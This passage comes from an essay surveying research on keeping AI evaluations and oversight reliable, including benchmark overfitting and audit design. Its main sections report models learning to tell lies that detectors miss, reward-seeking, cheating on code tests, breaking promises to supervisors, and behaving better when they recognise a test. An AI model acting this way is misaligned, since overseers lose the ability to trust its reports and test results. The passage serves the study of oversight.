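Bertran and colleagues also provoked overfitting by giving agents direct access to the hidden data and telling them to maximise their scores by any means. At 38 of 102 recorded improvements, the agents did over 10% better on that data than on fresh data. To detect this, the researchers condensed each agent's method into a short description and gave it to a new agent that had never had access to the hidden data. Genuine gains largely remained when the new agent used the method, but overfitted ones disappeared. The check caught every case of overfitting and wrongly flagged 9% of the genuine results. An overseer could use it without revealing any test items, if the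 developer's method can be repeated from a description.

### How far real leaderboards were overfitted

Ordinary competition has done much less damage than the attacks suggest. Researchers have collected new images for two heavily used image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and retested existing models. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones. The models' ranking hardly changed. A study of over 100 Kaggle competitions also found little serious overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes these findings as a deep surprise.

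One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Another, from Bertran and colleagues, is that successful methods are simple. A description of 32 tokens (pieces of words) was usually enough for a new agent to match the original agent's performance, and a description that short can hold little detail about particular test items.

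Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by training 36,000 small models. For each of 40 combinations of model type and benchmark, they repeatedly tried 30 random training settings and picked the best, either on a separate validation set or on the test itself. Choosing on the test inflated the score in all 40 cases, by between 0.1 and 2.8 points, though in 35 of them the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. If every developer chose on the test, only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings changed places. If only one developer did so, its model overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 cases.

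An overseer who only wants to know which model is more honest may therefore be able to tolerate some overfitting, if all developers do it equally. As with the disclosed exam questions, inflated scores matter more when there is a fixed pass mark. The experiment also used a mild form of overfitting, because its settings were random rather than chosen using earlier scores, as a developer's might be.

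### Detailed scores leak more

If an overseer reports separate rates for lies, misleading omissions and unadmitted cheating, a developer can see what to fix, but it can also overfit to each rate.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that the Ladder gives weaker protection when submissions are scored on several criteria. With one overall score, new records soon become rare. With several criteria, a submission can set a record under one weighting of them but not another, which means that many more submissions reveal something about the test. For any fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for k submissions still grows only as log k. But if the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the test size has to grow as √k. Going from 1,000 to a million submissions doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

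Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four collections of language-model tests. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. In one version, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In another, it saw the separate task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. On average, the attacker reached a first place on the reused test that its performance on fresh data did not justify in 49% of trials with overall scores and 95% with task scores. On one collection, HELM Lite, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development.

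### Drawing tasks at random

Developers can also game a test without fitting their models to its items. A developer that knows what kinds of task a test contains can neglect other kinds, just as Lazear's students study only the announced topics. The model does improve on what the test measures, so a search for leaked items would find nothing wrong.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. F is the set of all tasks that matter to society, each weighted by how much it matters. A task can be a single question or a whole benchmark. The evaluator wants the model to have the highest weighted average score over F, but it knows only some of the tasks. The developer may know others, for example from its own private tests.

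If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by training for exactly those. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee the best result for society as long as some tasks are missing from the set. Their proof adds one important task on which a different model would do better. For example, a developer that knows the lie test is entirely in English gains nothing by making its model honest in Swahili. The theorem shows that a loss can occur, but not that it will be large. In this example, its size depends on whether the model's honesty in English carries over to Swahili.

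Suppose the evaluator instead secretly draws one task at random from those it knows and scores the model on that. The developer is unsure what the evaluator knows, so it prepares for everything it thinks might come up. That may include tasks the evaluator has never heard of. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4B × TV

where B is the largest difference that two models could show on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the draw are from society's weights. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If English and Swahili matter equally but the developer thinks there is a 60% chance of English, TV is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the bound is informative only when TV is below 0.25.

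Random incentive contracts need a risk-averse agent, but this device also works on a developer that cares only about its average score. The developer must overestimate what the evaluator knows, because a developer that knows exactly which tasks the evaluator has will train only for those.

### What the developer learns over time

A single random task gives a very noisy score. If the evaluator averages k tasks, the variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across tasks. But each round also shows the developer k of the evaluator's tasks. Truong and colleagues consider a developer that knows every task in F, starts with beliefs that match society's weights, and updates them after each round. After t rounds, the loss is at most

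4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

where |F| is the number of tasks. The following figures are for 1,000 tasks, with a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks.

| | 20 tasks a round | 5 tasks a round |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | 4.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Tasks shown after 10 rounds | 200 | 50 |
| Largest possible loss after 10 rounds | 0.67B | 0.19B |
| Round from which the bound tells us nothing | 17 | 67 |

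The smaller sample keeps the developer uncertain for about four times as long, but it makes the score twice as noisy. The losses are upper limits rather than predictions, and a real developer might learn or retrain more slowly.

Many test-makers respond to leakage by writing new questions. LiveBench, for example, updates its language-model tests every month from recent sources. New questions stop a model from succeeding by memorising old ones. But if the new questions come from the same mixture of tasks, each round still reveals that mixture to the developer. If a lie test uses new press statements every month, for instance, the developer will learn to make its model honest in press statements.

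The evaluator therefore has to add kinds of task the test has neglected. It can find these through users' reports of failures the test did not predict, or by checking which languages and types of reasoning the test covers poorly. Truong and colleagues assume that in each round the evaluator finds a gap and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks near it. If ρ is 10%, the influence of the original bias falls to 35% after ten rounds and 12% after 20. What the developer has learned also becomes outdated, so with 20 tasks a round, its knowledge never amounts to more than about 200 current tasks. Some bias usually remains, because each correction covers only the area around one gap.

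Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and build a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated developer had to divide a fixed capacity among the skills. The evaluator knew only four of them, which left it with 90 tasks. The result stayed well below the best possible no matter how many of its tasks the evaluator published. With random tasks, a developer that knew all eight skills and had enough examples came close to the best result.

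Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With correction rates of 10% and 20%, the loss rose at first and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

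Their formula for the best number of tasks per round was less successful. It gave about 10 tasks at a correction rate of 1% and 12 at 10%, while the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. At the higher rate, though, a wide range of choices did almost as well. No real developer took part in the experiment, and the simulated models were lists of eight skill levels. The experiment shows that the mechanism works under the model's assumptions, but not how real companies would respond to a private test.

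### Noise and blind spots

An overseer may add noise to its results to protect people as well as test items. An audit of a deployed model can draw on private conversations or medical records, and differential privacy lets the auditor publish totals while limiting what they reveal about any one person. The auditor has a limited privacy budget to divide among the statistics it publishes. A statistic that gets a larger share needs less noise, so the way the auditor divides the budget affects which harms are easier to see.

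Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, study a developer that knows how the auditor has divided this budget and its capacity for follow-up investigations. The developer focuses on reducing the harms that the audit is most likely to expose. If an honesty audit measured outright lies precisely but misleading omissions only roughly, the developer would focus on reducing the lies and leave more of the omissions.

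In one of their examples, a model causes three equally large harms, the first of which matters three times as much to society as each of the others. If the auditor treats all three alike, the developer reduces each to 84% of its original size. If the auditor devotes 80% of the privacy budget and 60% of its follow-up capacity to the first, the developer reduces that harm to 69% but leaves the other two at 95%. Total harm, weighted by importance, is then 3.97 rather than 4.19, because the extra reduction in the first harm outweighs the smaller reductions in the other two.

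Burnat and Davidson prove that uneven noise makes things worse in a symmetric case with two equal harms, where the harder one to see matters at least as much as the other after allowing for how much of each the audit misses. In other cases, whether it does depends on how easy the more important harms are to see. They also wrote a procedure that divides the budget based on how the developer is expected to respond. In simulations, it reduced their measure of poorly observed harm by 5% to 14% compared with an even split when all harms mattered equally, and by 20% to 44% when they did not. Dividing the budget by importance alone achieved part of the second reduction, but the procedure still did 13% to 20% better. Whether real developers shift their effort in this way is untested.

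## Using a hidden lie detector in training

A developer that uses a hidden test to compare finished models may score a few dozen versions. If it uses a lie detector to set rewards during training, it scores every answer the model writes, and each score changes the model. The developer wants the model to learn not to lie, but the model may instead learn to tell the lies that the detector misses.

### How a model learns about a detector nobody has described to it

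Suppose a model runs an entertainment app, and its records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. An executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. During training, the model writes eight answers. Four admit the incident and four deny it, and the detector catches three of the denials. The developer gives a reward of 1 for the truth, −1 for a caught lie and 2 for an uncaught lie. An uncaught lie earns the most because a rater who doesn't know it is false prefers the reassuring answer.

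Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, compares each answer's reward with the group average, here 0.375. The truthful answers are 0.625 above the average, the caught lies are 1.375 below it and the uncaught lie is 1.625 above it. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write answers like the uncaught lie, including whatever sets it apart from the three caught lies. Hiding the detector from the model doesn't prevent this, because every reward carries some information about what the detector catches.

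A lie has to occur before training can reinforce it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in each batch of GRPO training the log-weight of a behaviour grows by

κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is its average advantage over the rest of the group and κη is a constant of the training set-up. A behaviour seen in 20% of attempts grows ten times as fast as one seen in 2% with the same advantage, and one that never occurs can't grow at all.

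### The one-third threshold

A simplified calculation shows when honesty pays under these rewards. Suppose the detector catches every lie with the same probability t, whatever the lie is. Lying then earns, on average,

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Honesty earns 1, which is more than lying earns once the catch rate t exceeds one third. Lying earns 1.4 at a catch rate of 20% and 0.5 at 50%. The deterrence condition is the same as for audits, with a gain of 1 from lying and a loss of 3 on detection.

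The calculation fails if the model can learn which lies pass. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of lie, and the detector always catches nine and always misses the tenth. Its catch rate is 90%, and a model that lies indiscriminately earns −0.7 on average. But a model that tells only the tenth kind earns 2 every time. The developer measured the catch rate correctly, but on a mix of lies the model no longer tells.

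A higher catch rate still makes it harder for training to find the lies the detector misses. If one answer in ten is a lie and the detector misses 1% of lies, the model will produce an uncaught lie about once in a thousand answers. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds successes this rare.

### The DolusChat experiment

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations they generated with other language models. Each conversation gives the model several facts and a question about them, and is paired with one truthful and one deceptive answer. The executive's question about the app comes from this set. An answer counts as deceptive only if the facts in the conversation directly contradict it.

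In the imagined setup, a developer has two kinds of rater. Cheap raters prefer the deceptive answer unless something alerts them to the lie, while expensive raters can recognise it. The developer pays for expensive ratings on 5% of the examples, about 3,000, and uses them to train a detector, a simple statistical classifier applied to a language model's activations at the end of an answer. When the detector flags one of the remaining examples, an expensive rater reviews it.

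The experiment simulated the raters with a formula. If the truthful answer has reward R₁ and the deceptive one R₂, the rater prefers the deceptive one with probability

e^R₂ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With rewards of 2 for an uncaught lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie, an uncaught lie beats the truth 73% of the time. By the same formula, a caught lie beats the truth about 12% of the time, although Cundy and Gleave state 5%.

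They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on these preferences in two ways. With GRPO, the model wrote several answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the preferences scored them. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learned from the fixed pairs of answers and not from answers it wrote itself, which makes DPO an off-policy method. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' answers to new questions, and its verdicts agreed with human ones 91% of the time.

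With GRPO, the outcome changed sharply at a catch rate of about 70% to 75%. Below that, the models lied in over 85% of their answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies. With DPO, deception rose only gradually as the catch rate fell, and stayed under 25% at realistic catch rates. Three of the runs illustrate the difference:

| Training method | Detector's catch rate | Deceptive answers after training |
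|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The threshold for GRPO is about twice the one third in the simplified calculation. The raters' preferences don't explain this higher threshold either. At a catch rate of 70%, raters following the formula prefer the lie in only about 30% of pairs, so a model that followed the average preference would have become mostly honest. The GRPO models evidently learned to distinguish lies the detector missed from lies it caught. They learned this indirectly, since the detector labelled the original examples but never scored the models' own answers during training.

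### Catch rate, exploration and drift

A developer can raise the catch rate by setting the detector to flag more answers, but this also produces more false alarms. On DolusChat, raising the catch rate from about 68% to 91% increased the share of honest answers flagged only from 0.1% to 1%, or from 10 to 100 in every 10,000. The developer pays for the extra reviews, so it has a financial reason to choose the less sensitive setting, but here that setting's catch rate was below the threshold.

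The second factor is exploration, meaning how much the model tries out its own answers during training. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between GRPO and DPO mainly to this, since both started from the same preferences. In GRPO, the model learns which of its several answers to the same question scored best, whereas in DPO it learns from only one pair per question, which makes it hard to separate the features that matter from the other differences between the two answers. The drawback of DPO is that methods that let the model explore usually produce better models.

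The third is the penalty for drifting from the original model. In GRPO, the developer subtracts β × D from the reward, where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Suppose the reference model tells uncaught lies 1% of the time and the truth otherwise. Because an uncaught lie gets a reward 1 higher than the truth, the policy that scores best after the penalty has odds of lying e^(1/β) times the reference model's. With β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, and the model should lie more than 99% of the time. With β at 0.5, it is 7.4, and the model should lie about 7% of the time.

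In the experiment, when the detector caught about 70% of lies, increasing the penalty (β) reduced deception towards zero. With β below 0.05, around 90% of answers were uncaught lies. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave think the answers were honest in that case because the reward model did not learn from the few uncaught lies among its examples.

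That is a fragile reason for a model to be honest. GRPO generally produced more deception at the same catch rate when it was given a more powerful reward model with access to the true rewards. The researchers also expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, so they might learn to exploit even a rare gap in the detector. But detectors work better on larger models, so they can catch more lies with the same number of false alarms. Models with one, three and eight billion weights showed no clear trend with size. Developers of reasoning models have also been lowering the drift penalty, so a strong penalty may be impractical for them.

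Cundy and Gleave recommend a catch rate above 90%, off-policy training, a strong drift penalty and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. The 90% figure shouldn't be taken as a general safety standard, because they used a single dataset and expect the exact threshold to vary with the data. They also trained their detector on the same kind of lies it later had to catch, whereas a developer whose model rarely lies might have to use lies from other sources. The detector read the original model's activations, so the results don't show what happens when it reads those of the model being trained. Training against monitors that read a model's chain of thought carries a similar risk, since the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing to misbehave.

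### What models learn about their graders

A model may also form a representation of its grader, the process that scores its answers, and act on what it believes the grader rewards. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking with an example. A model could rig its code to pass a set of tests, but it reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it writes the code properly. This model is seeking reward without hacking, and it might cheat as soon as it expects the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

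Such a model is hard to tell from an honest one, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believe about the grader, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and the longer paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the 30-point gap measures how much the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's.

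The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. If they described only the grader's preferences, a model that wanted to please its users might assume that users shared them. Stating the preferences in the prompt also works badly, because models may recognise that they are being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

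Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the job without it. This time the documents taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse.

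| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The two columns together show that the late model's honesty depended heavily on its belief that the grader rewarded honesty. An overseer who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude that training had made the model more honest. A second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

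Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models with known tendencies. It usually identified whom they had trained a model to please, though it was less successful with a model trained to please users. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open OpenAI model to reward-hack. The gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in that model, compared with 33 in the original model.

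The o3 result may not hold for every model, so the effect is worth measuring in each one. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, nevertheless thinks that current models fairly consistently become reward-seekers.

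If a model does seek reward, it can still guess that a secret detector exists. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The longer paper adds that this happened even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Training with a detector might therefore teach the model to be honest only where it expects a check.

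### Whether varied checks favour honesty

A developer could try to cover the gaps in any one detector by using several. Suppose it has ten detectors, each of which misses a different one of the ten kinds of lie, and secretly picks one at random for each answer. The chosen detector then catches any given kind of lie nine times in ten, so every kind earns −0.7 on average, which is less than honesty earns. This fails if too many detectors miss the same kind of lie. If seven of the ten miss it, that kind earns 1.1 on average, which is more than honesty earns.

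Using varied detectors discourages narrow tricks, because a trick that fools only one detector rarely earns a reward. But the model can still succeed against all ten by telling the truth, or by working out what the current check rewards and doing that. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues more generally that training reinforces a pattern more often if it applies in every context, which could favour reward-seeking.

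Some theoretical work predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, models mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in the training tasks can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at first.

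Neither argument implies that varied checks must make a model less honest, since honesty also works in every environment. If honesty and reward-seeking earn the same reward, the formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* implies that whichever is more common at the start grows faster. For example, if the model simply reports the truth in 30% of attempts and reasons about the grader in 3%, with the same advantage for both, truth-telling grows ten times as fast. Reward-seeking earns more only when the model can predict that a lie will pass. Varied checks are therefore most likely to favour honesty if the model is mostly honest to begin with, the detectors are accurate and nothing in the task reveals which detector is in use.

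OpenAI has had encouraging results with another kind of varied training, which rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of measures of aligned behaviour, including in areas outside the training and under adversarial pressure. But a competent reward-seeker would also do well on many such measures. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model with a single hidden detector and another with a changing set, then use Højmark and colleagues' method to see which copy's honesty depends more on its beliefs about the grader.

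## Tests kept out of training

Cundy and Gleave advise developers who train with a lie detector to keep a separate monitor out of training. A trick that gets past the detector may not work on a held-out test, so that test can show whether the model has become honest or has only learned to get past the detector.

The reserved test should differ from the training material in kind, not just in wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a reserved set of new chat questions would have missed the problem.

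Kaplan's own results suggest varying how the model runs, too. He trained a small open reasoning model on medical advice and raised the share of subtly harmful advice in steps. With reasoning on, which is the default, the model's answers to his test questions looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share grew, so an overseer who tested only the default setting would have missed almost all of this decline.

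A reserve can fail because training on something else weakens it, or because the model recognises it as a test.

### When training on one measure weakens another

In 2026, researchers at Aether Research trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming problems that counted as solved if the code passed one public test. The model could cheat by writing the expected answer into its code. Cheating could raise its success rate, which never got much above 60% in runs where it did not cheat.

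The researchers had six detectors. Four were monitors, meaning language models that read the trained model's work and rate how suspicious it looks. They used a weak monitor and a strong one, each in a version that read only the answer and a version that also read the chain of thought. The other two were probes, simple classifiers that read activations. In each run, the researchers trained against one detector and held out the rest. The model's reward was

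R − λS

where R is 1 if the code passes the test and 0 otherwise, S is the detector's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the penalty. If the detector has no suspicion of honest code, a penalty of 1 makes cheating pay only when suspicion stays below about 0.4. With a penalty of 0.5, cheating pays up to about 0.8.

A detector can fail in two ways after such training. The cheats may come to look less suspicious, or the detector may lose its power to tell cheats from honest work. Suppose the developer flags everything with a suspicion score above 0.5, and that individual scores stay close to these averages:

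| | Cheats | Honest work | Does the 0.5 threshold work? | Would another threshold work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Cheats look less suspicious | 0.4 | 0.1 | No | Yes, at 0.25 |
| Detector cannot discriminate | 0.9 | 0.9 | No | No |

The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a detector distinguishes cheating from honest work. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen cheat a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of honest work. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. On example solutions, the weak monitor had an AUROC of 0.9 and the strong one 0.99.

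The strong monitors mostly remained effective. The model never fooled them by much, and it tried to cheat against them only when the penalty was very low. Training against a strong monitor seemed to make most of the other detectors better at discriminating. Training against weaker detectors did more harm to the others. Training against a probe weakened all the monitors, and training against a weak monitor weakened the probes.

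In the worst case the researchers describe, the model was trained against the weak monitor that read both the reasoning and the answer. The strong monitor that read the same material was held out of training, but its AUROC still fell from 0.996 to 0.810. Given one cheat and one honest solution, it now rated the honest one as more suspicious 190 times in 1,000, up from 4. It still rated the cheats as suspicious, but now did the same for honest solutions. The weak monitors and both probes could no longer distinguish cheats from honest solutions at all, so a developer keeping a probe in reserve would have had no working test left.

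Across the runs, held-out detectors' suspicion scores for cheats seemed more likely to fall than to stop distinguishing cheats from other outputs. If that holds, a developer could often make a held-out detector useful again by choosing a new threshold after training, though the developer would need some outputs it knew to be cheats.

These results come from a few dozen runs with one small model on one kind of task, and the error bars are wide. The researchers put little weight on any single pairing of detectors, and could not have predicted whether training on one type would help or harm the other. The tasks also involved cheating in code rather than lying to someone. Still, the results show that a detector can get worse even when nobody trained against it. A developer that plans to train on monitors and evaluate with probes should first measure how training on the monitors affects the probes.

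### When to look at the reserve

In the Aether runs, the detectors that weakened tended to weaken gradually. A developer that checked its reserve a few times during training would have a better chance of noticing the decline than one that waited until the end. But each check tempts the developer to adjust the run until the results on the reserve look good, and the developer is then using the reserve to select the model.

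Suppose a dishonest model has a 10% chance of passing the reserved test by luck. If a developer retrains after every failure, gets another dishonest model each time and allows itself up to ten attempts, the chance that one of the models passes rises to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if no model learns anything about the test.

One compromise is to split the held-out tests in two, as Kaggle does with its hidden tests. The developer can use one part for a few checks planned in advance and leave the other untouched until training is over. This takes more test material, and if the model fails the final part, the developer needs another test to find out whether the fixes worked.

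### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness in 12 models. It used 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and programming sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange served a real need or measured performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

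The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, which means Opus 4.6 usually gave a test a higher score than a real exchange. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

Such measurements depend on which records and questions are used. All the models rated text written by Claude as more like real use than text written by GPT or Gemini, so a different mix of records can change the ranking. Li and colleagues picked the best set of questions for each model because a fixed set had underestimated some of them. Asking a model directly should show the most it can recognise, but only if it answers honestly, which nobody has checked. Asking directly also doesn't show whether the model would think about testing without being asked.

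### Recognition that the model does not mention

Developers usually look for spontaneous recognition in the chain of thought, where a model may write that the situation looks like a test. Figures from the UK's AISI, which Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite, show how misleading this can be:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
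|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An overseer who counted only spontaneous mentions would have thought the problem had shrunk by four fifths, when recognition had more than tripled.

Apollo Research had the opposite difficulty with Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) and *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* both report that the evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. The second, which names Apollo as the evaluator, criticises Anthropic for treating the outcome as a procedural footnote. AISI's low rate of stated awareness and Apollo's high one came from different tests, and a rate measured on one test can't be carried over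 to another.

Reading a model's activations might reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. In six open models, Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the network. They gave the models 1,000 prompts from the MASK lie test. At least 94% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses did contain one. The signal may partly reflect the style of the prompts rather than recognition, since a model can receive a test prompt without recognising it as one.

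To check detectors against a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. The sign appeared in almost every answer to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the researchers told the model it was being tested, the HarmBench figure rose to 94%. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading activations reliably predicted when the sign would appear. They consider this an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous clues.

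### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

Several experiments suggest that models misbehave less when they think they are being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo, describes work with OpenAI in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they deleted thoughts about being tested and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. Anthropic weakened features of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that were linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

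The clearest recent result concerns Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If a model like Fable 5.2 recognised half of its tests without being told, its measured cheating rate would be about 20%, while its rate on work it believed was real would be 34%.

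On peralice's wider set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, and at first seemed almost unbelievably honest. But some of its solutions used different numbers from the ones it claimed, and it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. peralice concluded that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5, and mainly avoided the recognisable traps. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

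Other studies find that awareness of being tested has little effect on models' behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed statements about testing in the reasoning of open models and found that the models' answers changed slightly at most. Anthropic reported only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5, although it mentioned tests much more than earlier models did. In Kaplan's experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed as much change as the others.

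These results conflict less than they seem to. A model can still recognize a test after its sentence about testing is deleted, so Knecht and colleagues' finding shows that such statements matter little but leaves open how much the recognition matters. The models also differ, and the two versions of Fable show that a single release can make a result outdated, so the null results are weak reassurance about the newest models.

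Anthropic's own audits suggest that awareness is becoming more influential. Its investigators use interpretability tools to look for test awareness, and a second model scores from 1 to 10 how far it shaped what the audited model did. cheema lists the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, the level at which awareness affected a concrete choice:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
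| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic does not estimate how the behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse. An overseer therefore can't use the 43% to correct the model's other scores. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company also acknowledges that awareness may be more common than it believes.

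A model that recognises a test may behave worse, either because it reasons that nothing in a simulation has real consequences or because it thinks the researchers want it to misbehave. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*. Even when they told models that the users were real, the models judged 15% to 55% of the exchanges to be tests. Baek and colleagues reason that if models behaved well whenever they suspected a test, they should also behave well after being told that the users are real. Yet models often misbehave in such experiments, perhaps because they sense that researchers are looking for misbehaviour. The argument assumes that a scheming model always acts on its suspicions, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that it might not. Under either explanation, the overseer learns how the model behaves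 when it thinks it is being tested.

### Keeping test descriptions out of the training data

A model is more likely to recognise a test if it has read about it. Hobbhahn describes a model that often wrote that it remembered earlier tasks, including ones where ChatGPT had to choose between honesty and misreporting, and attributed some of them to Redwood Research. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on information about how tests work may behave more safely in them without mentioning that information. Developers therefore need to remove a test's questions from the training data, along with papers and discussions that describe the test. Test-makers can help by adding a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets developers find and filter out copies.

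Filtering training data by a marker string works only for copies of the test that keep the string, and only if every developer filters. It also doesn't help when a model can search the web during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, leaked through academic papers, blog posts and software discussions. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

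Even perfect filtering would probably leave much of the problem unsolved. Apollo and OpenAI removed every example that mentioned testing from the data for one short training run, and the model's awareness of testing still rose. In a longer run of reinforcement learning, the share of responses that mentioned testing grew from 2% to 20.6%. Reward-seeking probably explains much of this growth, and a model can seek reward without having read about a particular test.

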